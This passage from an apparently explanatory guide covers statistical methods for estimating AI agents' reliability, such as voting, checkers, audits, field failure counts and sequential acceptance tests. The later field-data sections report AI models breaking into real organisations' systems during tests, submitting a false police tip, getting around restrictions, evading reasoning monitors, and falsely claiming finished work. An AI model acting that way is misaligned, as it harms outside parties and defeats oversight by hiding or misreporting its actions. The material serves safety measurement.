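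One task can affect another even when they are in different sessions. If the agent saves the wrong address on Monday, it may send a parcel there on Thursday, even if it remembers nothing from Monday. The shop would then have to group tasks by customer instead of by session. Its tests would also have to keep the changed records between tasks, because a test that restores the database after every run would never reveal the second failure.

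## Can a system's reliability be worked out from its parts?

Many agents have several parts. The invented shop might use one model to work out what a customer wants, a second to find the order and a third to pay the refund. If the shop knows how often each part fails, it can sometimes calculate how often the whole system will fail, which lets it compare designs before building them. The calculation is easy when failures are independent, but the parts of an agent often fail together.

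### Parts in series and parts that vote

Parts are in series when the system needs all of them to work. If three parts fail independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

failure probability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

With failure probabilities of 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%, the system fails on 1.99% of demands if the parts fail independently. Dependence between failures would change this figure little, because it always lies between the largest single probability (1%) and the sum (2%). Testing each part on the inputs it will receive inside the shop's system matters more. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that a later agent may correct an earlier agent's mistake, pass it on or turn it into a different one. A payment model tested only on correctly identified orders may behave differently when it receives the wrong order.

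A designer can also give the same job to three models and use the majority answer. If each fails independently with probability p, and the vote fails when at least two of them do, then

failure probability = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

Three models that each fail 5% of the time give a vote that fails about 0.7% of the time. But some causes, such as a missing refund policy, make all three fail at once. Write c for the probability of such a shared failure, and r = (p − c)/(1 − c) for the chance that a model fails when there is none. The vote then fails with probability

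Φ = c + (1 − c)(3r² − 2r³).

The program that combines the answers can also fail, for instance by treating "$40" and "40 dollars" as different amounts. If it fails with probability v, the whole system fails with probability v + (1 − v)Φ, which is never less than v.

| Design (invented figures) | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| One model | 5% |
| Three independent models, perfect voter | 0.7% |
| Three models, with a fifth of each one's failures shared | 1.5% |
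| The same, with a voter that fails 1% of the time | 2.5% |
| Any number of models, with the same shared cause and voter | At least 2.0% |

### Three models reading hazard statements

Tunctürk and colleagues applied this approach to a system that finds a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, captures it as images and reads off the official hazard statements. For the reading step, they compared single models with a vote that kept every statement reported by at least two of three models. Each model read saved pages for nine substances, ten times each, and a run succeeded only if its list matched the official one exactly.

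They used HIP-LLM to get a range of failure probabilities for each model across a set of priors, then combined the ranges in a Bayesian network, a diagram that links the probabilities of related events. In this network, the system fails if the voter fails or at least two models fail. They calculated the system's failure probability once from the low ends of the ranges and once from the high ends, assuming that the models fail independently and the voter fails 0.1% of the time. As a check, they applied HIP-LLM directly to the recorded votes.

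| | Failed runs | Range if runs are independent | Range by substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% | 11.9% to 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% | 32.7% to 56.4% |
| Vote, as calculated | – | 3.6% to 6.2% | 4.8% to 40.7% |
| Vote, as measured | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% | 0.4% to 32.2% |

In the calculation, the vote was much more reliable than the two weaker models but no more reliable than GPT-5-mini alone. On substances with several hazard statements, the low ends of the estimated failure rates were 10.2% for Gemini and 42.3% for Qwen. If these two models fail independently, both fail on 4.3% of those demands and outvote GPT-5-mini even when it is right. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore advise comparing a vote with the best single model, not the average one.

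They also tried assuming that the voter failed 5% of the time, which raised the range to between 8.3% and 10.8% and removed most of the advantage over Gemini. Shared causes of failure seemed to matter less, since the high end rose only from 6.2% to 7.2% even when all of GPT-5-mini's failures were shared. But their formula limits shared failures to a fraction of the best model's failures, so it leaves out causes that affect only the two weaker models. If every Gemini failure had coincided with a Qwen failure, the low end for the vote would have been about 8% instead of 3.6%.

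The vote did better in the measured runs than in the calculation because Gemini and Qwen never failed in the same run, whereas about three such runs would be expected if their failures were independent. This may have been luck. All of Gemini's failures were on one substance, and Qwen failed every run on three others. Seven substances have several statements, so if Gemini's one and Qwen's three were chosen at random from those seven, there would be no overlap four times out of seven.

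The ranges in the middle column are too narrow because the calculation treats ten runs on one substance as ten independent pieces of evidence. As evidence, Qwen's 30 failures in 70 runs on the harder substances are closer to 3 failures in 7. The last column counts each substance once, as a failure if most of its runs failed. The ranges then overlap too much to tell whether the vote is better or worse than GPT-5-mini. If a substance counts as a failure when any of its runs failed, the measured vote's range becomes 11.6% to 40.1%. These ranges still reflect only the choice of prior and leave out the chance variation from testing nine substances that the researchers picked by hand.

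The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. The exception was a run on acetone in which Gemini's server kept returning an error. With only two models left, both had to report a statement for the vote to keep it, and Qwen left one out. The network did not include this rule for missing answers, so it could not have predicted the vote's only failure. The study also left out earlier steps, such as capturing the page, where an error would give all three models the wrong page to read.

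### Why separately built parts fail together

Programs written by people who never met can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined all the programs that might be written for a job and let θ(x) be the share that would fail on input x. For two programs drawn at random from this population,

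chance that both fail = Σ P(x) · θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ(x).

The failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. Suppose models fail on 1% of the shop's ordinary requests and 41% of its hard ones, which make up a tenth of the total. The average is 5%, as in the first table, but a vote of three now fails 3.7% of the time instead of 0.7%. Voting increases the failure rate on requests that most models get wrong. If each model fails on a request 60% of the time, the vote fails on it 65% of the time.

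In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a program fails on average once in 5,000 inputs, and the designer wants a system that fails less than once in a billion. If failures were independent, five programs would be enough. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how much inputs really vary in difficulty, but with the spread they considered plausible, it takes 17.

The same arithmetic applies when one agent runs three times and takes the majority result. Agent A, which always fails on the same 2% of demands, still fails on all of them. For Agent B, which has a 2% chance of failing on any demand, the failure rate falls to 0.12%.

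Using different kinds of parts can help more. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs developed in different ways, as Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. For two kinds, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If each kind tends to succeed on inputs where the other tends to fail, a pair can fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

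Changing the model or programming language may not be enough to make failures independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, using coding agents in place of human programmers. They tested 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake of using the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them.

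Majority votes of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One program with 10,469 failures accounts for much of this gain, since the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting therefore mainly protected against choosing a very bad program, and 27 of the 48 had no failures even without it.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Different language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

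Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two replies was better. On one dataset, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so by the formula for effective sample size, their three votes carried as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The majority was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than the best judge. On a set of safety comparisons, the majority was right 68% of the time, less than the judges' average of 71%.

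Hossain and colleagues also tested a panel of six leading models: these three and three Gemini models. Adding five weaker open models cut the average correlation between errors from 0.44 to 0.19 and raised the majority's accuracy on the first dataset from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three-judge panel was more accurate, at 93.3%, even though its errors were far more correlated. Low correlation is therefore a poor goal by itself. Voting can still help when the members are accurate and some of their errors fall on different items. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations for online shop data provided only as much information as about 2.6 independent votes, yet it was more accurate than any of its members.

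Pairwise correlation is also a poor guide to how often every model fails at once. That rate limits the accuracy of voting, because a vote can't produce the right answer if no model has it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%) wrong. A standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. On 79 science questions, at least one model was always correct when the questions were multiple-choice, but every model failed on 10 of them when it had to write its own answer, which is closer to an agent's work.

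Chen also formed every possible group of three from 15 models. On hard questions, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. When the models were about equally good, a vote among different models was 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among repeated answers from the best one.

Dividing a task among several agents also creates more steps at which something can go wrong. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same computing budget. The effect of using a team ranged from an 81% improvement on financial analysis, where the work splits easily, to a 70% decline on a planning task whose steps depend on one another. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could complete more than 45% of the tasks.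 This threshold is rough, since the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in results. Still, an agent that already succeeds on 98.5% of its demands probably has little to gain from a team.

### Adding a checker

A checker can block a bad result before it reaches the customer. If the agent fails with probability p and the checker catches a share Se of its failures, the customer gets a bad result with probability p(1 − Se). The shop has to measure Se on its own agent's failures, because a checker that catches one model's mistakes may miss another's.

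In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check answers to school maths problems. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a very small model and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large, whose mistakes were more convincing. On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected some correct ones. These models are old, but any checker can have the same trade-off. In another experiment, the error rate measured by the checker stayed near 3% while the real rate varied between 14% and 32%. A company that uses the same checker to filter results and to monitor its system will not see the failures that the checker misses.

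More checks of the same kind bring diminishing returns, because the failures that pass the first check are the ones most likely to pass the next. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, considers a hypothetical checker that misses 30% of failures, with a correlation of 0.3 between its verdicts on the same failure. If a hypothetical agent fails on 1.5% of demands, one check reduces this to 0.45%. Five independent checks would reduce it to 0.004%, but five correlated ones would reduce it only to 0.07%, about 20 times as much. If a tenth of failures pass every check, no number of checks can bring the rate below 0.15%.

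Adding checks also increases false alarms. If each check independently rejects 2% of good results, five checks reject almost 10% of them. Han recommends changing the type of model or the source of evidence instead of adding more copies. For the shop, a program that compares each promised refund with the payment record is a good second check because it does not depend on how a model reads the conversation.

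The shop can easily estimate the correlation by running the checker twice on known failures by its own agent and counting how many pass both times. If 30% pass each check and 9% pass both, the two verdicts are independent. If nearly 30% pass both, the second check catches almost none of the failures that the first one missed.

### Adding human review

Human reviewers are another part that can fail. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They were often very confident even when they missed the defects, partly because they ran general checks that could not have revealed them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect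 on their accuracy.

The benefit of human review also depends on which cases reach the reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Suppose that before the agent acts, the shop sends its staff the 10% of conversations that look most doubtful, and that these include half of the failures. If staff correct 80% of the failures they see, the failure probability falls from 1.5% to 0.9%. If they also spoil 1% of the good conversations they review, it falls only to 1.0%. With a thousand conversations a day and 11 minutes per review, the reviews would take about 18 hours of staff time a day.

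### Testing the designs side by side

Separate failure rates for the parts cannot show whether a new part helps, because they leave out how often the parts fail together. The shop should run the old and new designs on the same random sample of demands and record every part's result on each one, including missing answers and how the voter handled them. It should use reviewers or payment records, rather than the checker under test, to determine which runs failed.

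Suppose the shop tries a single agent and a vote on the same 2,000 conversations in a simulation.

| Result (invented figures) | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Both designs fail | 15 |
| Only the single agent fails | 15 |
| Only the vote fails | 4 |
| Neither fails | 1,966 |

The single agent fails 30 times and the vote 19 times, a difference of 0.55 percentage points. The 15 conversations in which both fail don't affect this difference, so its standard error depends almost entirely on the 19 in which only one fails. The standard error is about √19 / 2,000, or 0.22 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. If the shop had tested each design on its own sample of 2,000 conversations, the standard error would have been 0.35 points and the same difference would have been inconclusive.

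The shop should then read the 15 conversations in which both designs failed. If the models were all missing the same policy or all received the same wrong order, adding more votes will not help, but supplying the policy or correcting the order lookup might.

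## What do failures in the field show, and when does the evidence expire?

Once an agent is in use, its logs show how it handles the real mix of customer requests, wordings and payment outages, so evaluators no longer have to guess what people will ask, as they did with the invented shop. But a log usually records what the agent did, not whether it was right, so failures are harder to count in the field than in a test.

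### What a field estimate needs

A count of failures becomes a rate only if the shop also knows how many demands there were, how likely each failure was to come to light, and which version of the agent was running. If the shop confirms r failures among N conversations, and a failure has a chance d of coming to light, then

estimate of p = r / (N · d).

Suppose the shop has 30,000 conversations in a month and 60 customers complain about genuine failures. If every failure leads to a complaint, the failure probability is 0.2%. If only one in six does, it is 1.2%. The shop can't tell from the complaints alone which figure is right. If it also changed the agent's instructions halfway through the month, the 60 complaints combine results from two different versions of the agent.

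A failure rate also depends on the unit used as the denominator. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Mythos Preview model, reports that monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one stretch of model output, and an agent may produce many in one task. If a task takes 20 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could affect from 0.01% to 0.2% of tasks, depending on how many flagged completions fall in the same task. The reported rate also excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

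### Failures that nobody reports

Customers complain about failures that they notice and that cost them something. At the shop, the month's failures might look like this:

| Kind of failure (invented figures) | Failures | Share that lead to a complaint | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund too small | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Refund promised but never paid | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| Refund too large | 100 | 0% | 0 |
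| Wrong advice | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Total | 360 | 17% | 60 |

Suppose an update halves the number of refunds that are too small and doubles the number that are too large. Complaints fall from 60 to 45 even though failures rise from 360 to 430, so a manager who watched only the complaints would think the agent had improved.

Complaints can still show that something is wrong. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse, for example by sending requests to the wrong servers. Users could see odd characters and broken code in Claude's replies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, internal checks did not catch the faults right away, and the company identified them only after many users had reported problems.

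People outside the conversation are less likely to notice a failure. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations had detected the intrusion before Anthropic told them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. One case shows how long detection can take. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, claiming to remember someone who matched a description. According to The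 Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police had not known about it. Their site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective.

Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms, so a checker that compared the run with the instructions might have passed it. We can't calculate a failure rate from this incident alone, because we would also need to know how many similar tasks Claude performed and how many other false submissions nobody has found.

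Delays in complaints also make recent failure counts too low. If the shop knows from earlier months that 40% of complaints arrive within a week, then 8 complaints so far about last week's conversations suggest an eventual total of about 20. Without that correction, a new version will nearly always look better than the old one, because its customers have had less time to complain.

### Searching the logs

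A company can search its logs instead of waiting for reports, but searches miss failures too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, and found the three intrusions. That search left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and these contained a fourth intrusion, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

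The search found all four, which is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. Anthropic already knew about these incidents, so they may have been easier to find than ones nobody had seen. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful failure rate, because the transcripts included training runs and the logs of helper agents, and in most of them Claude probably had no opportunity to break into anything.

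The most serious failures can be the hardest to detect. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. The monitors would have missed the incident Anthropic found most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its reasoning, which misled the monitors.

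A log also contains only one run of each demand. In one of the intrusions, a research model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. When Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the transcript, the model continued the attack in most runs. A near miss in the shop's logs may likewise have stopped short of failure by chance, so the shop should replay such conversations in a simulation.

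### Auditing a random sample

Reviewers can avoid the bias from selective complaints by checking a random sample of conversations. If they check 2,000 of the month's 30,000 conversations and find 24 failures, the estimated failure probability is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 1.8%.

The audit also shows how often failures lead to complaints. If customers complained about 4 of the 24 failures, the estimated share is one in six. The interval runs from 7% to 36%, so dividing next month's complaint rate by one in six would give only a rough failure rate. The shop still has to repeat the audit, especially after a change that could affect who complains, such as a new "report a problem" button.

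The random sample has to include conversations that crashed or that customers abandoned, which some logging systems drop. Reviewers also need records beyond the transcript. To catch a refund that the agent promised but never paid, they have to wait until the money should have arrived and then check the payment records. Reviewing 2,000 conversations would take about 370 hours at the 11 minutes per run that Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed. A model judge could reduce the work, but its mistakes would need the corrections described earlier.

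### Predicted and observed rates

Field data can also test a forecast. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, carried out the most detailed published test of this kind, at OpenAI. Their method has four steps:

1. It draws random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, along with everything that came before them.
2. It has the new model write the next reply in place of the old one.
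3. It uses another model to grade each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and treats the resulting rates as a forecast.
4. After release, it grades a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compares the rates.

The main test used GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The researchers registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for seven kinds of misbehaviour that would also matter in an agent.

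| Misbehaviour | Old model, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
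| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The first row is impressive because the forecast was within 5% even though the rate more than tripled from one model to the next. The last row is a bad miss, because the forecast was far below the old model's rate and the true rate was three times above it.

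OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, both across all its forecasts and across the 20 for GPT-5.4. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the model before it would also have given a median error of about 1.5, because many of the rates barely changed. The formal test showed no evidence that the simulation was more accurate overall than this assumption.

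The simulation is more useful when behaviour changes. It beat the no-change assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. Across three releases, it also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in the rate of disallowed content, such as hate or violence. Tests built from prompts that had caused trouble in the past got 7 right.

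However, five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Multiplying every forecast by four would have made 19 of the 20 at least as high as the observed rate, so a company that wants a cautious figure could add a margin based on its own past errors.

### Where the forecast errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. In a perfect simulation, these replies would have matched the production rates. They did not, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software generating the test replies differed from the software serving customers, and say they have since fixed this. The shop should therefore run its test through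 the same servers, settings and filters as its live service.

The same model graded the simulated replies and the real ones, so the comparison would not reveal mistakes it made equally often in both. Close agreement shows that the simulation resembles production, but both rates could still be wrong. The rates are per reply, so false claims of finished work could affect up to about 2% of conversations with eight replies.

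Because the sample is limited, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. After the release, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. A kind that occurred in 2.86 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 20 times in that sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team could therefore rule out new kinds of misbehaviour at least that common, provided its search detects every kind that appears ten or more times. The only evidence for this assumption is one earlier case, the calculator trick, which the search would have found before the release of GPT-5.1.

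Models often recognise tests, which gives real conversations another advantage. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of runs in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, traditional tests will understate its failure rate.

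Agents are harder to replay because their tools change things, so rerunning last month's sessions with an untested version could pay the same refunds again. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had a second model imitate the tools. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool results and read-only access to some services. Another model then tried to pick the real session out of each pair. It chose the imitation 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions also gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. This is good evidence that the imitation is realistic for a known model, but forecasting a new model is harder because it may use its tools in ways that the old records don't cover.

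A company without its own logs can use public ones, with some loss of accuracy. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT data. The invented shop would probably do worse with WildChat, since few of those conversations are about parcels.

### What makes the evidence expire

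If the operational profile or the agent changes, the old failure probability is out of date, but the shop may still be able to use some of the evidence it was based on.

| Change | What goes out of date | What the shop can keep |
|---|---|---|
| New model or instructions | Failure rates for all demands | The operational profile and the test demands |
| New tool | Failure rates for demands where the agent might use it | Results for other demands, after a spot check |
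| New customers or season | The operational profile | Failure rates within each class, with new weights |
| New definition of failure | The recorded verdicts | The logged runs, which reviewers can grade again |

Zhao proposes attaching a record to every reliability claim, listing the exact configuration, a date for review and the changes that require an earlier review. The configuration includes the model, its instructions, the documents it can retrieve, its filters, and how the service caches replies and routes requests. Faults in Claude's service in 2025 made replies worse although customers were still using a model with the same name, which shows why the record should include routing.

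A model's rate of misbehaviour can change even when no new model is released. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour weekly and found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes to the system's instructions, which the researchers could not separate from changes in use. A rate measured in a model's first week may therefore be a poor guide to its rate in the sixth week.

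Comparing the months before and after an update therefore mixes the effect of the update with everything else that changed. The shop should instead run both versions during the same weeks, assign customers to them at random, and audit the same number of conversations from each.

### A replacement that should be better

Developers usually replace an agent because they think the new version is better. They can still end up too optimistic after testing it if they use their beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues showed in a 2020 analysis, which Zhao cites, that this can happen even when someone is certain that the new system is better. This prior is therefore not cautious, even though it assumes no improvement.

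An invented example shows why. The shop thinks it equally likely that the old agent fails on 0.1% or on 1% of conversations. The new agent is certainly no worse. It also fails on 0.1% if the old rate is 0.1%, but on only 0.5% if the old rate is 1%. The new agent then completes 300 test conversations without a failure.

| | Old agent's prior, reused | Prior that reflects the improvement |
|---|---|---|
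| Possible failure rates before the test | 0.1% or 1% | 0.1% or 0.5% |
| Average failure rate before the test | 0.55% | 0.30% |
| Chance of the higher rate after 300 clean runs | 6% | 23% |
| Average failure rate after the test | 0.16% | 0.19% |

The supposedly cautious prior gives the more favourable result. An agent that fails 1% of the time would seldom pass all 300 tests, so a clean result nearly rules out that rate. The same result is weaker evidence against a 0.5% failure rate, because an agent with that rate would pass much more often. By ignoring the improvement, the shop assumed that a bad new agent would fail often enough for the test to catch it.

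In practice the shop is not certain that the new version is better. Suppose it is 95% confident that the old agent fails on less than 1.5% of conversations, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 5% plus 10%, or 15%, so the shop can be at least 85% confident that the new agent also fails on less than 1.5%. It could use this as the partial belief in conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior consistent with that belief. The shop still needs evidence for the 90% figure, for example from running both versions on the same logged requests.

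### Reliability growth

Software engineers have long used failure records to predict how fast a program will improve as developers repair it. In the Goel–Okumoto model, the expected number of failures found by time t is

m(t) = a · (1 − e^(−bt)).

Here a is the number of failures that would eventually appear, and b sets how quickly they appear. The rate of new failures at time t is a · b · e^(−bt), which always falls. The model suits a program with a fixed stock of faults, each of which causes one failure before someone repairs it perfectly.

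Suppose the shop fits a = 50 and b = 0.1 per week. After 20 weeks it expects to have found 43 failures. New ones should then be arriving at 0.7 a week, with about 4 more in the next ten weeks. In week 20 it switches to a new language model, which fixes none of the existing faults and adds 20 that appear at the same rate b. It should now expect about 17 failures in those ten weeks, four times the forecast. The fitted curve could not have predicted this increase, because the formula does not allow the rate to rise.

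The model's other assumptions are also doubtful for agents. A new sentence in the agent's instructions may fix one kind of refund and break another. If an agent can fail by chance on any request, there is no finite set of separate faults to remove. The curve counts only the failures people find, so it will also flatten if reviewers get tired or customers stop complaining. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* derives the Goel–Okumoto curve as a limiting case of its Markov chain of agent steps when failures are rare, but the derivation starts from one fitted chain, and updating the agent changes that chain.

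The shop could start a new curve at every major update and measure t in conversations instead of weeks, so that a busy season doesn't look like a decline in quality. It should also keep every past failure as a test for later versions. Passing those tests shows that the old faults have not come back, but gives little evidence about new ones.

### Accepting a version

Before launching a version, the shop has to compare its evidence with a requirement. Zhao's billing service needs a 95% upper bound below 2.5%, and he supposes that an assessment gives an estimate of 1.8% and a bound of 2.9%. The service is not accepted because the bound is over the limit, even though the estimate is under it. The evidence is too weak to rule out a true rate over 2.5%, but it does not prove that the rate is that high.

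About 12 failures in 667 conversations would give those two numbers. If failures continued at the same rate, the bound would drop below 2.5% after roughly 1,450 conversations. A larger planned test might therefore have led to acceptance.

The rule for withdrawing a version already in service can be different. If the shop withdrew its agent whenever the upper bound rose above 2.5%, it would withdraw good agents just because it had audited few conversations. It could instead call the agent unacceptable only when the lower bound is above 2.5%, and collect more data when 2.5% lies between the two bounds. For failures that could hurt someone, it might prefer to withdraw the agent while still in doubt.

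### Looking at the data more than once

A shop that narrowly misses its limit will be tempted to test a few more conversations and check again, but ordinary confidence bounds do not account for repeated checks. If the shop calculates an ordinary 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points during a long test, there is about a 19% chance that at least one interval will miss the true rate, compared with 5% for a single interval. If the shop kept testing and recalculating forever, an interval would eventually miss.

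Sequential methods give guarantees that hold however often people check the results. One of the simplest uses a running score. To show that the failure probability is below 2.5%, the shop picks a lower rate that it hopes the agent achieves, say 1%, and starts with a score of 1. Each success multiplies the score by 0.99/0.975, raising it by about 1.5%, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.025, cutting it by 60%. The shop accepts the agent if the score reaches 20.

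If the agent really fails 2.5% of the time, the average multiplier is

0.975 × (0.99 / 0.975) + 0.025 × (0.01 / 0.025) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1,

so the score does not grow on average. If the agent is worse than that, the score shrinks on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, a score of this kind that starts at 1 has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The shop can check it after every conversation and still accept an unfit agent at most 5% of the time. The method is a one-sided form of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

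The flexibility costs some extra conversations. The table shows how many the shop needs before it can accept the agent.

| Failures | Fixed test, with the size chosen in advance | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 197 |
| 1 | 188 | 258 |
| 2 | 250 | 319 |
| 5 | 418 | 502 |

With a fixed test, the shop has to choose one row of the table before it begins, whereas the running score lets it move down the table as failures occur. Testing an agent that fails 1% of the time would take about 500 conversations on average.

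The shop must choose the hoped-for rate before seeing the results, and an overly hopeful choice can make a good agent fail. With 12 failures in 667 conversations, the score would be 0.37. An agent whose true failure rate is 1.8% meets the 2.5% limit, but its score would tend to shrink, and its chance of ever passing would be only slightly better than even. If the shop had chosen 1.8% as the hoped-for rate, the same agent would be sure to pass eventually, after about 2,700 conversations on average. The guarantee also requires independent demands, a reliable oracle and a single version of the agent. If the agent is updated during the test, the shop has to restart the score at 1.

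### Watching for a change after launch

After launch, the shop mainly wants to know whether the agent has got worse. It can keep a similar score that rises with failures, and reset it to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This is a standard method called CUSUM. Without the reset, months of good service would push the score close to zero, and it would then take far too long to rise if the agent got worse.

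Suppose the agent normally fails in 1% of conversations and the shop wants to detect a rise to 4%. The shop multiplies the score by 4 after each failure and by 0.96/0.99 after each success, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold A. While the rate stays at 1%, false alarms occur on average at least A conversations apart.

If reviewers audit 20 random conversations a day, they read 7,300 a year. Setting the alarm threshold at 7,300 should keep false alarms to no more than about one a year. The shop would then detect a jump to 4% after about 340 audited conversations, or 17 days.

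Complaints can give a faster warning because they can come from any of the day's 1,000 conversations. If one failure in six leads to an immediate complaint, the jump raises complaints from about 1.7 to 6.7 a day. A CUSUM on complaints, with its threshold set at 365,000 to keep the same yearly false-alarm rate, would detect this in about three days. It would take longer if customers were slow to complain, and it might never raise an alarm if the new failures were overly large refunds.

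The shop therefore has reason to run both. After either alarm, it can return customers to the previous version, if it has kept a working copy, and audit an extra random sample from the suspect days to estimate how many customers the agent failed.
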